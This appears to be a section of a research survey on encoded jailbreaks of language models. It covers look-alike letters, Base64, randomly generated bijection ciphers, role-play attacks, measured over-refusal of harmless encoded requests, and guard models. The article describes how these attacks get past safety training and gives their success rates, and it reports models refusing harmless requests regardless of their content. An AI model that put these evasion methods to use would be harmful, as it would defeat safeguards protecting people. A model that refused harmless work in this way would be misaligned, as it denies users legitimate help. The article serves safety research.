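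These results suggest that recognizing harm, refusing and writing the harmful answer are partly separate processes. If so, a disguised request would get past safety training because the model failed to recognize the harm or failed to refuse, but the answer would come from much the same parameters as any other harmful answer. Pruning those parameters might therefore protect against an encoding that nobody had foreseen, though it would not show which of the two failures had occurred.

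### Refusing without regard to content

All of these studies look for cases in which a model refuses too little. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues showed that an unfamiliar notation can also make a model refuse almost everything. They used the 100 harmful requests of a benchmark called JailbreakBench and its 100 harmless requests on matching themes, and sent both through the same disguise. From the results they calculated the harm gap:

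harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

The gap is 1 if a model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both equally often, no matter how high the rates are.

The main disguise replaced 21 Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same and placed the text in a short prompt that identified the encoding. A word like "cocoa" looks unchanged to a person, but the computer receives different characters. The four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, could read such text in 88% to 98% of cases.

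| Model | Harmful refused: plain | Harmful refused: look-alikes | Harmless refused: plain | Harmless refused: look-alikes | Harm gap: plain | Harm gap: look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 99% | 10% | 99% | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 91% | 11% | 30% | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 93% | 16% | 48% | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 91% | 1% | 63% | +0.37 | +0.28 |

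Under the disguise, Llama no longer distinguished between harmful and harmless requests, but a test with only harmful requests would rank it the safest of the four because it refused 99% of them. Qwen refused slightly fewer harmful requests and still answered most of the harmless ones. Mistral's refusals rose from 38% to 91% on harmful requests and even more on harmless ones, from 1% to 63%. A test with only harmful requests would miss the second increase and make Mistral appear much safer than before. Of the four models' drops in harm gap, only Mistral's could be due to chance.

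An AI judge classified the replies and counted those that only repeated the encoded text as refusals. This could have inflated the refusal rates, so Zhang and colleagues recalculated the gaps without those replies. For Llama on prompts written with look-alike letters, the gap changed by only 0.002.

Part of what looks like a model's response to encoded text is sometimes a response to being told that the text is encoded. In a further test, the researchers announced an encoding but left the request in ordinary letters. The announcement alone reduced Llama's harm gap from +0.83 to +0.16, because the model now refused 83% of the harmless requests. For Qwen, the announcement made almost no difference, and the gap fell only when the letters changed as well. SelfCipher's success in 2023 also depended on telling a model that ordinary text was a cipher, though in that case the model gave harmful answers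 more often.

The results differed for a second encoding, the bold letters that Unicode provides for mathematics. Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of +0.18. Tülu refused 44% of harmful requests and 6% of harmless ones. Both models refused far fewer harmful requests than in plain text, the failure Wei and colleagues described. Qwen kept a gap of +0.77, close to its gap in plain text. Mistral couldn't read the bold letters and refused everything. Because the same model can refuse too much in one unfamiliar notation and too little in another, a general claim about what "encoding" does to safety is likely to be wrong.

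More training helped, but it didn't remove the difference between encoded and plain text. Tülu's developers published the model after each of three training stages. From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose from +0.55 to +0.80 in plain text and from +0.20 to +0.46 with look-alike letters, so the shortfall barely changed, from 0.35 to 0.34. Over the same stages, the refusal rate for harmful encoded requests went from 99% to 94%, a change that could be due to chance. Someone looking only at the refusal rate would have missed the improvement or mistaken it for a slight decline.

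These four models are small by current standards, and none of them could read Base64, so the rates do not carry over to GPT-4 or its successors. The point about measurement still applies to those models. Safety training can fail on unfamiliar input because the model refuses too little or because it refuses regardless of content, and a test that uses only harmful requests cannot detect the second failure. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, which studies prompts that have the same meaning but different structures, had already reported over-refusal of ciphers in 2025. It attributes both failures to the same source, because in each the form of a request changes the outcome when only its meaning should.

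Few other studies have measured how often models wrongly treat harmless encoded requests as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and found just one that did, by Handa and colleagues, which tested requests in cipher. The rate reached 40% for one model. Neither of the 2023 replications included such a test, so it is unclear whether the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which refused 518 of 520 harmful requests in Base64, had learned to recognize harm in Base64 or simply to refuse anything written in it.

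## Whether more capable models are more vulnerable

Wei and colleagues argued that scale, meaning larger models trained on more data, would not by itself solve mismatched generalization and could make it worse. This may seem counterintuitive, because a larger model understands requests better and might be expected to recognize disguised ones more often.

Their reasoning uses the two sets described earlier. As a model grows, it gains abilities, and each one, such as reading another cipher, adds inputs to C, the set of inputs it can act on. S, the set of inputs where its safety training works, grows only if developers extend that training or if refusal happens to generalize far enough. Any new input outside S joins the vulnerable region. Abilities also combine. A model that knows both Spanish and leetspeak can read leetspeak in Spanish, so the number of possible disguises grows faster than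 the number of abilities.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" gives a different reason why larger models would still have competing objectives. The reinforcement learning behind InstructGPT rewarded good answers but also penalized the model for drifting from its earlier behavior and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. A model of any size trained this way has to trade safety against those other aims.

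Neither argument implies that a larger model is easier to jailbreak overall. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red teaming, makes the similarly limited claim that many attacks based on mismatched generalization work only on capable models such as GPT-4. It calls the weakness a property that emerges with scale.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The original evidence came from running the same 32 harmful requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Base64, GPT-3.5 gave one harmful answer and two refusals, and the other 29 replies were unclear. It also failed the harmless test question, so the rate was low because it couldn't read Base64. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer with Base64 and with the five attacks that worked best on GPT-3.5.

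| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AIM (role play) | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Developer mode with rant (role play) | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Role play placed in the system prompt | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Developer mode, version 2 (role play) | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Restrictions on writing style | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Base64 request and answer | 0.03 | 0.34 |

All five did worse on GPT-4, while Base64 did better. Payload splitting and the elaborate combination attacks also failed on GPT-3.5, which could not follow them. Between these two models, scale changed which attacks worked but did not make the larger model more vulnerable to every attack. An attacker who tried every method would have succeeded on all 32 requests with GPT-3.5 too.

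The models differed in more than size. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, so better safety training may account for much of the drop in successful role-play attacks. The choice of attacks also biases the comparison slightly, because the strongest attacks on one model tend to look weaker on another. These objections apply less to the Base64 result, because an attack written in Base64 cannot work on a model that cannot decode it.

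*Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) compared three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. On 50 harmful requests written in code, safety declined as model size increased. The smallest model was safer at least partly because it could not read the code. When the researchers asked in code for the capital of France, the 8B model repeated "World!" over and over, the 70B model replied "Paris" and the 405B model answered in a full sentence. This inability would no longer protect a model of the smallest size once it learned to read the code.

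### Codes that a model learns on the spot

A model either reads Base64 or doesn't, so Base64 is only a rough test of how scale affects vulnerability. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) used randomly generated bijections, codes that map each letter to a unique replacement, and could adjust their difficulty. The models had to learn each code within the conversation, which the 2023 cipher study had found models unable to do. A model can therefore read inputs well beyond the notations it saw in pretraining.

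Attacks succeeded most often at intermediate difficulty. The smaller models understood the request and usually gave a standard refusal when a code changed the text only a little, but produced repetitive or meaningless text when it changed too much. Huang and colleagues also gave models the multiple-choice knowledge exam MMLU in the same codes, and scores fell steadily as the codes became harder.

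They then compared models within the Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, using 35 harmful requests and six attempts at each. The strongest model in a family tended to have the highest peak success rate. It also had a higher exam score at that peak, which suggests that its harmful answers could be more competent. For Gemini models, success kept rising as the codes became easier, with no peak.

Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are jailbroken more severely. Their larger test, on the 320 requests in the HarmBench benchmark, supports this less strongly. In the second column of figures, a success means that at least one of eleven older encodings worked, including Base64, ROT13 and Morse code.

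| Model | Newly learned codes | Any of eleven older encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 39.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 28.1% |

Haiku is the weakest of the three Claude models and Sonnet the strongest, yet the new codes worked about equally well on all three. GPT-4o resisted them slightly better than the smaller GPT model, although attackers had 40 attempts at each request on GPT-4o and 36 on the smaller model. The older encodings worked less often on the more capable Claude models but more often on the more capable GPT model. Every model was highly vulnerable to a code suited to its abilities, but the table shows no consistent increase in vulnerability with capability.

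### Overload or mismatch

Huang and colleagues also propose computational overload as an alternative to mismatched generalization. A model conversing in a difficult code has to translate, work out an answer and judge whether the request is harmful, all with limited computation. If translation uses too much of it, the model judges harm less well. In this explanation, the request gets through because the code is demanding, whereas under mismatched generalization it gets through because the code is too unlike the safety data.

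The peak at intermediate difficulty is consistent with both explanations. A code that replaces more letters is harder to use, but it also looks less like English. Under mismatched generalization, the easiest codes would lie in S, the hardest outside C, and the model would be vulnerable to those in between. The falling exam scores show that hard codes impair a model's abilities in general, but they don't show that impaired judgment lets harmful requests through.

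An experiment could distinguish overload from mismatched generalization by varying how hard a code is for a model separately from whether the model has seen refusals in it. Researchers could train a model on ordinary conversations in a code, with no examples of refusal, until it used the code easily. If overload is the problem, the model should then refuse harmful requests in the code more often, but mismatched generalization gives no reason to expect this. Researchers could also teach a model to refuse in a code without making the code easier to use, which should help much more if the problem is unfamiliarity.

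Another approach keeps the request in plain English and adds unrelated work. Wei and colleagues did something close to this in 2023 by placing harmful requests among unrelated ones. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 14 of the 32 harmful requests, and Claude v1.3 to 15. Wei and colleagues attributed this to mismatched generalization, but overload would also explain it.

The two explanations make different predictions about scale. If overload is the cause, a more capable model should have more computation to spare for any given code, so attackers would need harder codes. If mismatch is the cause, a more capable model would still be vulnerable unless its refusals also extended to the code. The older encodings became less effective across the Claude models, which fits overload, but Anthropic may simply have trained the later models on those encodings.

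### Persuasion and the capability gap

For attacks that rely on persuasion, the evidence more clearly suggests that more capable models are safer. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models write jailbreaks for other language models, in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first removed the attackers' tendency to refuse. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam mentioned above, and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

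More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. To describe the pattern, Panfilov and colleagues converted exam scores and success rates to a logit scale:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

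The constants describe the median trend across the targets. When the attacker and target have equal scores, the formula gives a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 60% would succeed about 8% of the time against a target that scores 80%, and about 71% of the time if the scores were reversed. Panfilov and colleagues infer that human testers, whose abilities stay roughly fixed, will find it harder to jailbreak future models by these methods.

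Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than the trend predicted from their capability scores, which the researchers attribute to unusually heavy safety training. Llama 2 also had a reputation for refusing harmless requests. Since developers rarely disclose how much safety training they do, the researchers used general capability as a stand-in for a target's defenses. More capable models may also have had better safety training, so we can't tell from the trend how much of their resistance comes from capability itself.

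None of the four attack methods relied on encoding. An attacker's success correlated most strongly with its scores in social science subjects, and the researchers speculate that psychological insight helps. A capable target may recognize manipulation more easily, which would also fit AIM's lower success on GPT-4. An encoded request works only if the target can decode it, but persuasion requires no special skill from the target. The finding is therefore compatible with the 2023 argument, but it shows that greater capability does not always make models easier to jailbreak.

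### When decoding helps the model refuse

In 2023 Wei and colleagues suggested that a later model, such as GPT-5, might be able to follow instructions in ROT13. OpenAI's o1 could read it by the end of 2024. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives an example in which this ability did not create a new weakness, which suggests that abilities do not always advance faster than safety training.

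The user asked o1, in ROT13, for help hiding payments from the police, and told it to reply in plain text without printing the decoded message. o1 writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, it decoded the message letter by letter, identified the attempt to trick it, compared the request with OpenAI's policy and decided to refuse. GPT-4 had once refused a Base64 request after writing it out in English in its reply, but o1 decoded the message before replying, so the user's instruction about the reply could not prevent the decoding.

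OpenAI trained its models to reason this way. It began with a model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It then gave a model its safety policies along with various prompts and collected answers whose reasoning referred to the policies. OpenAI removed the policies from the prompts and trained on these examples so that the model would learn to recall the policies without seeing them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with a second model that could read the policies scoring the answers.

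Reasoning can turn an unfamiliar request into a familiar one, so the decoding skill that enlarges C can enlarge S too. Wang and colleagues' experiment with reasoned refusals also suggests this. The 2023 argument still applies to abilities that a model uses without examining what the user wants, but it no longer implies that every new notation will be a weakness.

A single example chosen by the developer is weak evidence of how often this works. OpenAI reports strong generalization to out-of-distribution situations, and says that o1 resists jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models without refusing too many harmless requests. Its announcement gives no separate rate for encoded requests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, points out that the jailbreaks in these tests were essentially designed for models that did not reason about policy. Goldstein and colleagues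 found that o1 was much more likely than its preview version to block conversations in code, but they could still get past its defenses.

Reasoning ability does not automatically protect a model. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found that models trained to reason about mathematics or code could reason their way into complying with harmful requests, for instance by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. In o1's system card, OpenAI credits reasoning about policy with better resistance to known jailbreaks, but warns that greater intelligence also brings new risks.

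Newer models still have this problem. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) found that several frontier models could learn an unfamiliar cipher when answering without a reasoning stage. Their refusals were often weaker in the cipher, though how much weaker varied widely between models.

### Testing safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues' 2023 paper proposed safety-capability parity, concluding that future models would probably need safeguards built from models of similar sophistication. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it. The paper adds that the people who label training data may also struggle with disguised text, and that future models might hide messages inside ordinary-looking prose.

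One way to pursue parity is to broaden safety training. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that safety training in 43 languages also reduced attack success in 16 languages not included in the training. Models can therefore learn to refuse in cases beyond their training examples when those examples are varied enough. The result may not carry over to ciphers, though, because human languages have far more in common with one another than randomly generated codes do.

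Another way is to add a guard, a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks anything harmful. Huang and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the target, using three models as guards on both its input and output. Without a guard, their attack succeeded on 73.8% of the HarmBench requests. They also sent 100 harmless requests in code to see how many each guard would block.

| Guard model | Effect on attack success | Harmless requests blocked |
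|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | down 9 points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | down to almost zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | down 10 points | 0% |

Haiku stopped the attack only by blocking nearly everything, much as some small models refuse prompts written in look-alike letters regardless of content. Sonnet, a guard as capable as the target, lowered the success rate by just 10 points, barely more than the weaker GPT-4o mini did. It had the advantage of blocking no harmless requests, but it tripled the cost of running the system because each reply now required three calls to Sonnet.

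Matching the guard's capability to the target's was not enough here. Wei and colleagues suggested that such parity might be necessary but did not claim it would be sufficient, so this result does not refute their proposal. The test was also severe, because the attacker had six attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed. A guard could therefore catch many individual attempts and still barely lower the overall success rate. Huang and colleagues gave the guards instructions for spotting unsafe content but did not train them on encoded conversations, so Sonnet as a guard may have had the same blind spot as Sonnet as a target.
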